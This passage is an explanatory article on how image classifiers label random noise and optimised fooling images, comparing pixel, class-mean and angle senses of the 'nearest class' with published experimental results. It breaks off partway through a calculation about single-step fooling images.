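# Do image classifiers assign unfamiliar synthetic images to the nearest known class?

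## How a classifier chooses a class, and three meanings of "nearest"

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the weights, the numbers used in these steps, until the network gives the right label to most of a large collection of labelled images. The list does not grow after training, so the network returns one of the listed labels even for a picture of television static or a pattern drawn by an optimisation program.

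People often explain this by saying that the network puts the unfamiliar image into the nearest class it knows. That may be right, but "nearest" has at least three meanings here, and they can give different classes for the same image. In a looser sense of the word, the statement is true of every classifier by definition.

### From pixels to a named class

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values, one per pixel. Each layer of the network computes a new list from the previous one. The list computed by the last hidden layer is called the feature vector, h.

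Each class on the label list has its own weight vector w, with as many entries as h, and a single extra number b, the bias. The raw score of the class, its logit, is

w·h + b

where the dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The classifier names the class with the highest logit.

Most classifiers also report probabilities, computed with the softmax formula. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the classifier's confidence. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it doesn't affect which class the classifier chooses.

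Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Beggas (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* that the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 give exactly the same probabilities. An image with low logits for every class can therefore get the same confidence as an image with high logits for every class.

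The usual training loss for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to its correct class. Beggas notes that this loss approaches zero as the correct logit grows relative to the others but never reaches it at any finite logit, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further. The loss includes only training images, so the network's response to anything else, such as television static, is a by-product of training.

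### Why no part of the space is empty

A class's region is the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to that class. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) states formally that if a classifier assigns exactly one class to every point in the input space, the class regions cover the whole space without overlapping. The decision boundary consists of the points where two regions meet and their classes tie for the highest score.

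With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible images in the MNIST format, and the training set contains 60,000 of them. A digit classifier also assigns a digit to all the others, nearly all of which look like static.

This design rests on what textbooks call the closed set assumption. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, which is built on the implicit assumption that no other classes exist. Without this assumption, the task is considerably harder because there is no limit to the possible unknown classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gave an early account of the assumption's practical effects. A network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified a picture of rocks as "baseball" and a fish of an unlisted kind as "hammerhead".

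Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, a survey of methods for recognising unknown classes, explain that regions extending well beyond the training images help a classifier recognise new images of the known classes, since a new photograph of a cat never exactly matches an old one. But when the regions fill the whole space, every unknown image also falls inside one of them. The survey describes a measure of this problem called open space risk, which is the fraction of the volume labelled as a known class that lies far from any training image. A classifier that cannot abstain labels the whole space, so its open space risk is the share of the space that is far from the training images, which in 784 dimensions is almost all of it.

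A classifier is forced to choose a class by its last step, which takes the largest probability. Softmax often gets the blame, but it is only partly responsible. It requires the probabilities to add up to 1, which they could do by being spread evenly across the classes. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) contrasts softmax with a design that scores each class separately, so that an image can score low on all of them. A program that then returns the highest of those scores still names a class every time.

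### Three meanings, and a fourth that is empty

The plainest meaning of "nearest class" is the class of the training image with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences from the new image. A standard network does not make this comparison, and its answers can contradict it. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that a network classified as "scuba diver" after nearly invisible changes, although the altered picture was still almost the same as the original pixel by pixel. Images that look alike can also be far apart in pixels. If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an unusual image may lie close to ordinary ones in raw pixels and far from them in the space a network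 has learned, so any statement about distance has to specify the space.

The second meaning uses distance in that learned space. The class mean, m, is the average of the feature vectors of a class's training images, and the nearest class is the one whose mean is closest to h. Some classifiers use this rule. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained networks so that the nearest class mean would be correct for classes with only a handful of labelled examples. When choosing among five unfamiliar classes of small photographs, where guessing gets 20%, their method reached about 49% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 68% with five. They also found that squared straight-line distance worked much better than a measure based on angles. A standard classifier, though, stores weight vectors and biases and never computes a class mean.

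Under the third meaning, the nearest class is the one whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with h. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to what the network computes, and some networks always choose the nearest class in this sense, as the next part shows.

Each of these three meanings can be false of a given image, so each is worth testing. In a fourth usage, "nearest" means "has the highest score", and every classifier then assigns every image to the nearest class by definition. It is easy to slip into this usage without noticing. Oursland treats a class's distance as minus its logit, and later writes that an out-of-distribution image, one unlikely to come from the source of the training images, goes to the class with the lowest distance. Given the definition, this means only that the class with the highest logit has the highest logit. (A positive logit also makes the "distance"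 negative, which no ordinary distance can be.) Oursland states that the paper's main theorem holds without the distance reading, but the sentence about out-of-distribution images is not evidence about where they go.

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to the feature vectors of a network trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses each vector using a few active units out of many. For each class, they identified the core features, which are the units most active on its training images. They then tested nature photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Photographs that the classifier labelled "plant pot" strongly activated the core features of that class and hardly activated those of "rosehip". Averages over all the classes showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the classifier assigns an unfamiliar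 image to the class it most resembles.

Part of this result follows from how the images were selected. The classifier computes its plant-pot logit from the same feature vector that the autoencoder re-expresses, so photographs chosen for a high plant-pot logit were always likely to show plant-pot features. The result also compares the assigned class with all the other classes taken together, whereas a test of "nearest" would need to compare it with the runner-up. The outsiders activated the core features of their assigned class less strongly than its real members did, which is more informative because nothing in the scoring rule required it.

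### What the dot product compares

Any dot product can be rewritten using lengths and an angle. With |w| and |h| for the lengths of the two vectors,

w·h + b = |w| |h| cos(angle) + b

The length |h| belongs to the image and is the same for every class. The other three quantities vary from class to class. Class i beats class j when

|h| × (|w_i| cos(angle_i) − |w_j| cos(angle_j)) > b_j − b_i

If the biases are equal, the right-hand side is zero and |h| cancels. If the weight vectors also have equal lengths, the condition becomes cos(angle_i) > cos(angle_j). Cosine decreases steadily from 0 to 180 degrees, so the class with the smallest angle wins. If either the biases or the lengths differ, the classifier assigns some feature vectors to a class at a wider angle. *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* (2019) gives the boundary between two classes with the biases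 included, and this boundary reduces to equal angles only once the weight vectors have length 1 and the biases are removed.

When weight vectors differ in length, the class with the longer one normally wins over a wider range of angles, as Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They leave biases out of their analysis because, they say, biases make almost no difference to performance. This claim concerns accuracy on ordinary test images. It does not settle how biases affect an image whose feature vector is very short (small |h|), where they have more influence.

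Some classifiers, by design, choose a class using only the angle between the image's feature vector and each class's weight vector. The best known is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It turns each class name into a weight vector, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its final step as a linear classifier with no bias and with feature and weight vectors scaled to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(angle), so the class with the highest score is also the one whose weight vector has the smallest angle and shortest distance to the feature vector. That distance is measured to a weight vector made from text, not to the average of the class's images.

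### The nearest-class-mean rule is a linear rule

It is tempting to think of the nearest-class-mean rule as a safer kind of classifier, one that keeps each class close to its own examples. A short calculation shows otherwise. Expand the squared distance from h to a class mean m:

|h − m|² = |h|² − 2 m·h + |m|²

The term |h|² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class comes out smallest. Drop it and divide the rest by −2, which turns the smallest into the largest. Choosing the smallest |h − m|² is the same as choosing the largest

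m·h − ½|m|²

This has the form w·h + b, with the class mean m as the weight vector and −½|m|² as the bias. Snell and colleagues give the same result with the weight vector and bias doubled. *From Link Prediction to Linear Community Detection* (2026) proves the version above as a lemma about networks of linked points.

So the rule has flat boundaries like any other linear classifier, and its regions also fill the whole space. Take two class means at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a feature vector at (1,000,000, 0). The vector is 999,999 units from the first mean and just over 1,000,000 from the second, so the rule assigns it to the first class even though it is far from both. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams*, recall the known result that the distances to the nearest and farthest of a set of points also tend towards the same value as the number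 of dimensions rises.

Every linear classifier is also a nearest-centre rule, though sometimes only in a weaker sense. Ma and colleagues give the exact condition for the strict sense. A linear classifier assigns each point to the class with the closest centre, where each class's centre is ½w, if each class's bias equals −¼|w|², where w is that class's weight vector. Otherwise, the rule is a power diagram, which subtracts a fixed amount for each class from the squared distance to its centre and chooses the class with the smallest result. In both cases the centres come from the weights and need not be near the means of the training images. Whether training tends to bring the centres and means together has to be tested, and the main evidence that it does concerns a pattern late in training known as neural collapse.

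### A case where score, distance and angle disagree

Two classes in a two-dimensional feature space are enough to show how the meanings differ. Suppose class A has weight vector (2, 0) and mean (1, 0), class B has weight vector (0, 1) and mean (0, 1), and neither has a bias. The classifier labels both means correctly, since the scores for A and B are 2 and 0 at (1, 0), and 0 and 1 at (0, 1). Now consider a feature vector at (6, 10).

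| At the point (6, 10) | Class A | Class B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 12 | 10 | A |
| Distance to class mean | 11.2 | 10.8 | B |
| Angle to class weight vector | 59° | 31° | B |
| Score under the nearest-class-mean rule | 5.5 | 9.5 | B |

The classifier assigns the point (6, 10) to A with 88% confidence, although B is nearer in both distance and angle. This happens because A's weight vector is twice as long as B's. If the vectors were equally long, the boundary would lie 45 degrees from each. Instead, it lies about 63 degrees from A and 27 degrees from B, and the point falls between the two boundaries.

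That strip is a wedge that starts at the origin and widens with distance from it. Together with its mirror image on the other side of the origin, it covers about a tenth of all directions. Near the two class means the rules give the same class, so a test would need unusual feature vectors, rather than familiar images clustered tightly around those means, to show which rule the classifier follows.

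Another weakness of measuring by angle is that the nearest class can change even when the classifier's probabilities don't. Subtracting the same vector from every class's weights shifts all the logits for a given image by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) from both weight vectors gives (1, 0) for A and (−1, 1) for B. The logits at (6, 10) become 6 and 4, and the probabilities stay the same for every possible input. But the angles are now 59 degrees for A and 76 for B, so A has become the nearer class. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different nearest classes by angle, so anyone who makes a claim about the nearest class in this sense needs to specify which set of weights it applies to.

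Distances to class means avoid that problem because they do not involve the weights, but they can change when the classifier's output does not. Beggas shows that if a vector n has the same dot product with every class weight vector, the feature vectors h and h + n get identical probabilities, however long n is. Such directions always exist when the feature vector has at least as many entries as there are classes. Moving along one of them takes the image away from every class mean and can change which mean is closest.

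### Wrong class and excessive confidence

Every label on the list is wrong for a picture of static, so a wrong choice needs no further explanation, but high confidence does. The softmax formula allows a network to give its chosen class a probability as low as 10% with ten classes, or 0.1% with a thousand, for images unlike its training data. Bendale and Boult report that only a small fraction of unknown images get low probabilities for all classes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that were unrecognisable to people but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence.

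The two faults come from different parts of the arithmetic. Beggas subtracts the logits' average and treats the result as a vector, whose direction determines which class wins and whose length determines how concentrated the probabilities are. Dividing both logits in the example by ten, from 12 and 10 to 1.2 and 1.0, lowers the confidence in A from 88% to 55%, but the answer is still A. Such scaling can lower a classifier's confidence without correcting any of its labels.

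In a classifier without biases, each class region in feature space is a cone with its tip at the origin. Lengthening a feature vector without changing its direction therefore keeps it in the same region and raises the classifier's confidence. If the vector starts in the region of a wrong class, the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label.

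## Random noise images and the classes they are given

A noise image, whose pixel values are drawn at random, is the cleanest input for testing whether a classifier picks the nearest class, because nobody chose it to resemble anything and no optimiser pushed it towards a label. Any preference for some classes over others therefore comes from the network. Most experiments use Gaussian noise, in which each pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve.

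### How confident networks are about noise

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) devote an appendix of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would put in none of the classes. They generated 10,000 images of 784 pixels, drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gave them to several classifiers trained on MNIST. They counted an error whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. They also ran 1,000 noise images through a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, bird and truck.

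The main network was a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The two comparison models were softmax regression, which has no hidden layers and applies the class weight vectors directly to the pixels, and a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored centre.

| Classifier | Training images | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
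|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate probability for each class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network with softmax | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The second row shows that errors fell by about 30 percentage points without softmax's requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, but two thirds of the noise images still got a confident label. The third row shows that the problem doesn't require a deep network either.

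The RBF network's 0% means only that no class ever scored above 0.5. Its highest-scoring class was still a digit every time, but its confidence falls as inputs get farther from its centres, as a later theorem shows precisely.

The scale of the noise probably matters too. Half of these pixels are negative, which is impossible in an image file. A typical noise image also has a length of 28 as a vector, compared with roughly 9 for an MNIST digit with pixels between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models built from linear parts give more extreme predictions further from the data.

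Other networks classify noise with much less confidence. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) reports testing Inception-v4, a network trained on ImageNet, on 100 noise images. The leading class was "kite" (in ImageNet, the bird of prey), with an average probability of only 8%, followed by "envelope" at 3%. An even spread over the thousand classes would give each 0.1%, so the network clearly favoured "kite", but it would have made few errors by the 0.5 criterion. High confidence on noise is therefore common but not inevitable, though the preference for particular classes is harder to avoid.

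### A few classes take nearly all the noise

Goodfellow and colleagues found that errors on noise images were spread unevenly across the ten classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were classified as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were classified as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. Yet a single optimised step from a noise image produced an image classified as a truck every time, so a class that receives no random noise is not necessarily hard to reach.

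Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST test on a much larger scale, giving a million noise images to a small convolutional network that labelled 99.2% of real test digits correctly. The network labelled most of the noise images as 8, the digit that Goodfellow and colleagues' network never chose. Two other networks, one with a single hidden layer and one recurrent network that read each image row by row, never labelled noise as a 1.

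Borji and Lin suggest that 8 may be the most common label because it shares a lot of structure with other digits. This explanation doesn't fit well with the other experiment, in which a network trained on the same digits never labelled noise as 8. The two experiments differed in network design and possibly in the brightness of the noise, so they don't show which difference changed the most common label from 5 to 8.

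*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a test of four ImageNet networks on 1,000 Gaussian noise images with the same mean and variance as ImageNet's photographs.

| Network | Most common label for noise | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | chain mail, 99.3% | prayer rug, 0.3% |
| VGG16 | doormat, 98.9% | sandbar, 1.0% |
| DenseNet121 | prayer rug, 93.6% | chain mail, 6.0% |
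| ResNet50 | window screen, 78.8% | jean, 13.7% |

So four networks that learned the same thousand classes have four different favourites, and each gives its own favourite most of the noise.

Borji and Lin also ran an ImageNet test, and the results were even more lopsided. Instead of white noise, they used images made by adding up small striped wave patterns, with random weights drawn from the range found in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the images had some of the smoothness and edges of real pictures. They fed these images in at 32 by 32 pixels to networks trained at 224 by 224. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned all one million images to a single class, leaving 999 classes empty, and DenseNet201 left 998 empty. ResNet101 and ResNet152 used more classes but still left over half of them empty. The unusual image size could account for part of this, so these figures are weaker evidence about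 noise than the table above.

The same kind of structured noise produced a milder skew on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing at the networks' normal input size. Of a million images, 48% were classified as bags, 22% as pullovers and 18% as shirts, while three images were classified as sandals.

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, trained a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10 and found that it labelled nearly all random noise "bird". Retraining from different starting weights gave the same result, as did other designs such as VGG-16. Dai concludes that the dataset probably determines which class noise is given. However, Goodfellow and colleagues' "frog" results came from the same dataset, so the dataset can't be the only factor.

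The idea of a default class is easier to see in Dai's networks with only two classes. A network trained on planes and dogs sorted other photographs much as a person might, labelling 95% of ships and 86% of trucks "plane" and 86% of horses "dog". It labelled noise "plane" 99.7% of the time. A network trained on cats and dogs also labelled most horses "dog", but it labelled 93% of ships, 92% of planes and every noise image "cat". To a person, ships look no more like cats than like dogs, so the network seems to have used "cat" partly as a label for images with no sign of a dog.

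In *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, Fan and Yezzi (2018) argue that training teaches a network both what an object is and what it is not, so a classifier with no class for exceptions picks whichever class it hasn't ruled out.

### What the average noise image looks like

Although classifiers assign most noise images to one class, the labels they give the rest are not arbitrary. Borji and Lin showed this with a method from research on human vision. Psychologists show people noise images, record what they report seeing, and average the images that got each answer. The average estimates the template the person was matching against the noise.

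Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that their convolutional network had assigned to each digit. For the digits 0 to 7, the average resembled the digit. They then used the ten averages as a crude classifier, which takes the dot product of a real test digit with each average and picks the class with the largest result. It was right 25.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing, although no real digits had gone into the averages. Mixing an average with fresh noise in equal parts also raised the chance of getting that digit's label from 10% to 21%. Using the average of the digit's real training images instead raised it to 84%, so the noise averages carry some information about the classes but work much less well than averages of real images.

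The averages can work as templates for classification even when they don't look like the classes they represent. Those from logistic regression (also called softmax regression) did not resemble digits, yet they classified 47.6% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, the averages had no recognizable content but still reached 23.7% accuracy, not far below the 28.7% Borji and Lin got with the average training photograph of each class.

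For a classifier without hidden layers, a short calculation explains why the method works. Take two classes, A and B, with no biases, and Gaussian noise z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier names A whenever

d·z > 0, where d = w_A − w_B

The part of z perpendicular to d does not affect the choice, so it averages to zero over all the images assigned to A. The average of those images therefore points exactly along d, so noise labelled A must, on average, match A's weights better than B's.

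The match is tiny, though. The average noise image for A has a length of √(2/π), or about 0.8, while a single noise image of 784 pixels has a length of about 28. A typical image labelled A is therefore about 88 degrees away from the direction that decided its label. This slight tilt becomes visible only when many images are averaged, and in Borji and Lin's experiment, recognisable digits began to appear after about 10,000 images.

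The network labelled most of the noise images 8. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back into the network, nine got their own label, but the average for 8 got "2". Averaging removes the grain, so all ten averages are smooth, and the network labelled none of them 8. This suggests that its preference for 8 was more likely a response to the grain, which every noise image has, than to any faint 8 hidden in the noise.

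### Why one class wins

Dai ruled out the simplest explanation for why the "bird" network favours that class for noise, which is that "bird" has the largest bias. If the network's filters respond to nothing in the noise, the feature vector h is close to zero, each logit w·h + b is close to b, and the class with the largest bias wins. But the bias for "bird" was not the largest, and w·h was not small for noise. Dai also looked at whether bird photographs spread unusually widely through pixel space, which might mean they surround the noise, and found nothing special about them. Dai did not test a remaining guess, that bird photographs have noisier backgrounds.

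Class frequencies in the training data don't explain why networks assign noise images to some classes more than others. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images for every class. ImageNet's classes vary in size, but *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that the categories networks favoured for photographs with heavy added noise did not match the training frequencies.

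A better explanation is that nearly all noise images produce nearly the same feature vector, even though any two of them differ at almost every pixel. A convolutional network applies its filters at thousands of positions and then pools the results. Noise is statistically the same at every position, so the pooled response hardly changes from image to image. With 224 by 224 independent positions, a filter's average response would vary between images by only 1/224 as much as its response varies between positions. Nearly all noise images would then be assigned to the class whose weights and bias give their shared feature vector the highest logit. This accounts for Dai's finding that w·h was not small, and for the shares above 90% on ImageNet.

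Even a slight bias toward one class can give that class nearly all the noise images, as the two-class example shows. Suppose the 784 pixels are now uniform between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The difference between the two logits, d·x, has a fixed part, which is half the sum of d's entries, and a random part, whose standard deviation is about 0.29 times the length of d. If the average entry of d is 5% of the entries' typical (root-mean-square) size, the fixed part is 2.4 times the standard deviation of the random part, and A gets 99% of the noise images.

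Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, prove a general version of this. Let f be an output between 0 and 1, such as one class's probability, for images of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that f changes slowly enough to satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) |x − y|

for every pair of images. Then for an image of uniform random pixels, f lies within t of its median value with probability at least

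1 − L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n)

The distance from an all-black to an all-white image is √n, so L = 5 means that an image must change by at least a fifth of that distance for the output to go from 0 to 1. At CIFAR-10 size (n = 3,072), at least 92% of noise images then give an output within 0.05 of the median. If the leading class's median output is more than 0.1 above every other class's, nearly all noise images get the same label.

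The guarantee weakens quickly for steeper networks, and at L = 10 it covers only 29% of noise images. Adversarial examples show that ordinary networks can change their output over distances much shorter than a tenth of the way from black to white. The lemma requires the limit on steepness to hold everywhere, so it does not strictly apply to these networks. They may well be flatter around noise than around photographs, and plots by Somepalli and colleagues suggest that they are. On planes through CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels, the class regions were large and smooth, and belonged to the frog, bird and automobile classes.

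In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave white noise to vision transformers trained without labels. These networks cut an image into square patches and compute features for each patch. The researchers subtracted each image's average feature vector and calculated the share of the remaining pattern across the patches that recurred from one noise image to the next. A share of 1 means that the pattern is identical for every noise image. In the last block of the network, the share was 0.22 for DINO, 0.76 for its successor DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. Lin and colleagues trace the difference to a training task in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. The result shows that a large modern network can respond to almost any noise image in almost the same way. It doesn't show which label noise would get,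 because these networks have no list of classes.

None of this predicts which class a network will assign. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* proposes that networks start from "base classes" of simple shapes, such as grids, and move away from them only when an image provides further evidence. Chain mail, doormats and window screens have a fine repeated texture, as static does. But the idea came after the results, the kite doesn't fit it, and it doesn't explain why BN-Inception assigned chain mail when doormats and window screens were also on its list. Texture may limit the likely classes, while details of each network may determine which of them it assigns.

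A classifier can be trained not to assign noise to its known classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, with no loss of accuracy on real images. Fan and Yezzi added a "random noise" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and in their main tests the classifier put fewer than 6 of 10,000 real test images in that class. Noise is easy to distinguish from photographs, but ordinary training does not reward a network for distinguishing them.

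### Which meanings of "nearest" survive

Pixel distance predicts these labels poorly. As with distances to class means, the length of the noise image z is the same in every comparison and drops out, so its squared distance to a training image t reduces to |t|² − 2 z·t. For noise with mean 0, the second term is as likely to increase the distance as to reduce it, while |t|² is smallest for images with little ink. Among MNIST digits those are mostly thin 1s, so a rule based on the nearest training image should label a large share of Goodfellow and colleagues' noise as 1, but their network's most common label was 5. Nobody measured the distances in that experiment, but the network's labels are very unlikely to have followed them.

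Distance to class means in feature space is harder to judge from these experiments. Borji and Lin compared the average activations of noise and real CIFAR-10 images in the same class. These averages were very similar in the layer just before the class scores and less similar in earlier layers. Borji and Lin point out that the similarity in that layer follows from how the noise was selected, since noise must produce roughly the right features there to get the label. The similarity is also weak evidence about distance, because a feature vector can point roughly towards a class mean and still be far from it or closer to a different mean.

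The angle between the feature vector and the class weight vectors best accounts for the labels, with two reservations. First, Dai's check shows that "bird" led because of the dot product w·h and not the bias, but the dot product also depends on the length of w, which Dai did not separate from the angle. Second, the match seems to be mostly between a class and noise as a group, rather than individual images. Most noise images get the class that best fits the features all noise shares, and chance differences between images decide the labels of the few that get another class.

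### Blank and scrambled images in image-text models

Models that combine images with language don't have a fixed list of classes, but a user can give them one. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked five such models to classify images as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They started from photographs of objects in which people see a face, such as an electrical outlet, and made two kinds of control image by shuffling the tiles of the face-like region or replacing that region with a patch of its average colour. None of the images was white noise. They described the categories with bare names, with phrases such as "a human face", or with phrases that also covered face-like patterns. The table shows the share of 400 plain colour patches that each model labelled human.

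| Model | Bare names | "A human face" | Face-like patterns included |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 43% | 31% | 4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88% | 87% | 28% |

These models give some answers more often than others for empty images, just as the older classifiers do for noise, and the most common answer depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model. When Chen and colleagues simply asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person in every one. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) found a similar dependence on the question with Gaussian noise. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "No" to 69% of one type of question about objects in the noise, but only 10% and 15% of two other types.

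CLIP is the most useful case here because it is designed to choose the nearest class by angle. When Chen and colleagues changed the class descriptions but kept the images and the network fixed, the nearest class for their colour patches changed. Under the "a human face" description, CLIP ViT-B/32 also labelled 86% of the scrambled regions human, compared with 19% of the intact ones. When Chen and colleagues instead gave each category four descriptions, and described "other" with concrete phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", neither CLIP model labelled any colour patch human.

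## Images optimised to score highly for a chosen class

To make a fooling image, a person chooses a class and a program alters an image until the classifier is confident of that class, whether or not the picture looks like anything. Nguyen and colleagues made such images for LeNet, a small digit classifier trained on MNIST, and AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results were unrecognisable patterns and static.

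### How the search works

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images through random changes and selection. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. The version they used, MAP-Elites, stores one image per class, namely the one that has scored highest for that class so far. Each step has three parts:

1. The program picks a stored image at random and makes random changes to it.
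2. The classifier computes the probability of every class for the changed image.
3. The changed image replaces the stored image of any class for which it scores higher.

A single run produces images for all thousand ImageNet classes, and a descendant of the best "lizard" image can replace the current best "bagel" image if it scores higher for that class.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately: 784 grey levels for a digit, and three colour numbers for each of 256 by 256 pixels for ImageNet. The values start as random noise, and at first each has a 10% chance of changing when the program alters the image. Pixels change independently of their neighbours, so the results look like static.

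The other encoding stores a small pattern-generating network, known as a CPPN, which takes the position of a pixel, (x, y), and returns its brightness or colour. The network's units apply simple functions. For example, a sine of y gives stripes that repeat from top to bottom, and a bell curve of x gives left-right symmetry. One change to the network can alter the whole picture. The encoding can also produce recognisable objects. People had used it on the website Picbreeder to breed pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name the breeder had given them.

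Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which does use the network's weights. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the chosen class, changes all the pixels slightly to raise that probability, and repeats. They started from the average ImageNet image plus very faint noise and stopped when the network's confidence reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable too. Adding blurring and similar constraints made the images clearer but lowered the network's confidence.

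### Confidence depends on the effort spent

On MNIST, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations (rounds of changes) for both encodings. On ImageNet, the directly encoded images had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. The patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly, so a typical pattern scored about as high as a typical correctly labelled photograph.

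A recent repetition shows that the 21.59% figure came from stopping the search too early, not from a lack of high-confidence static images for most ImageNet classes. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, ran both encodings on AlexNet and two newer designs, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They first roughly matched the original effort, with 2,000 classifier calls per class for patterns and 8,000 for static, and then allowed 50,000 per class for both. The table gives median confidence over the thousand classes.

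| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, original effort | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns, 50,000 calls | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static, original effort | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static, 50,000 calls | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Scattered pixels on black, 50,000 calls | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

Newer designs were not reliably harder to fool. ResNet-50 was harder to fool with patterns than AlexNet, but the transformer was by far the easiest to fool with static.

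The last row comes from SPOOF, the simpler search that gives the paper its name. It starts with a black image and repeatedly replaces one randomly chosen colour value of one pixel with a random value, keeping each change that raises the network's confidence in the chosen class. After 50,000 attempts, 96% to 99% of the pixels in the typical image were still unchanged, depending on the network.

These near-black images are strong evidence against classifiers labelling images by pixel distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1, changing 3.6% of them, as in the typical image for the transformer, moves the image at most 74 units from black. Two such images are at most 105 units apart, while a plain mid-grey image is 194 units from black. The transformer therefore gave a thousand different labels to images that were all close to black and to one another.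 A rule based on the nearest training image would very probably have assigned most of them to the classes of a few unusually dark photographs.

### One step from noise

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such long searches were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They took an image of Gaussian noise, calculated how each pixel affected the probability of a chosen class, and changed the pixels once in the direction that raised that probability. If this failed, they tried again with new noise. On their CIFAR-10 network, a single step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks. Airplanes were the hardest class, with a success rate of 24.7%, so they needed about four attempts.

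A calculation for a classifier with no hidden layers shows why one small step can be enough. Let d be the weights of the chosen class minus those of the class currently in the lead. For noise z with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the two logits, d·z, has a typical size of |d|. Now move every pixel by a small amount ε, up where d is positive and down where it is negative. This raises the chosen class's logit relative to the leader's by

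ε × (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) ≈ 0.8 ε √n |d|

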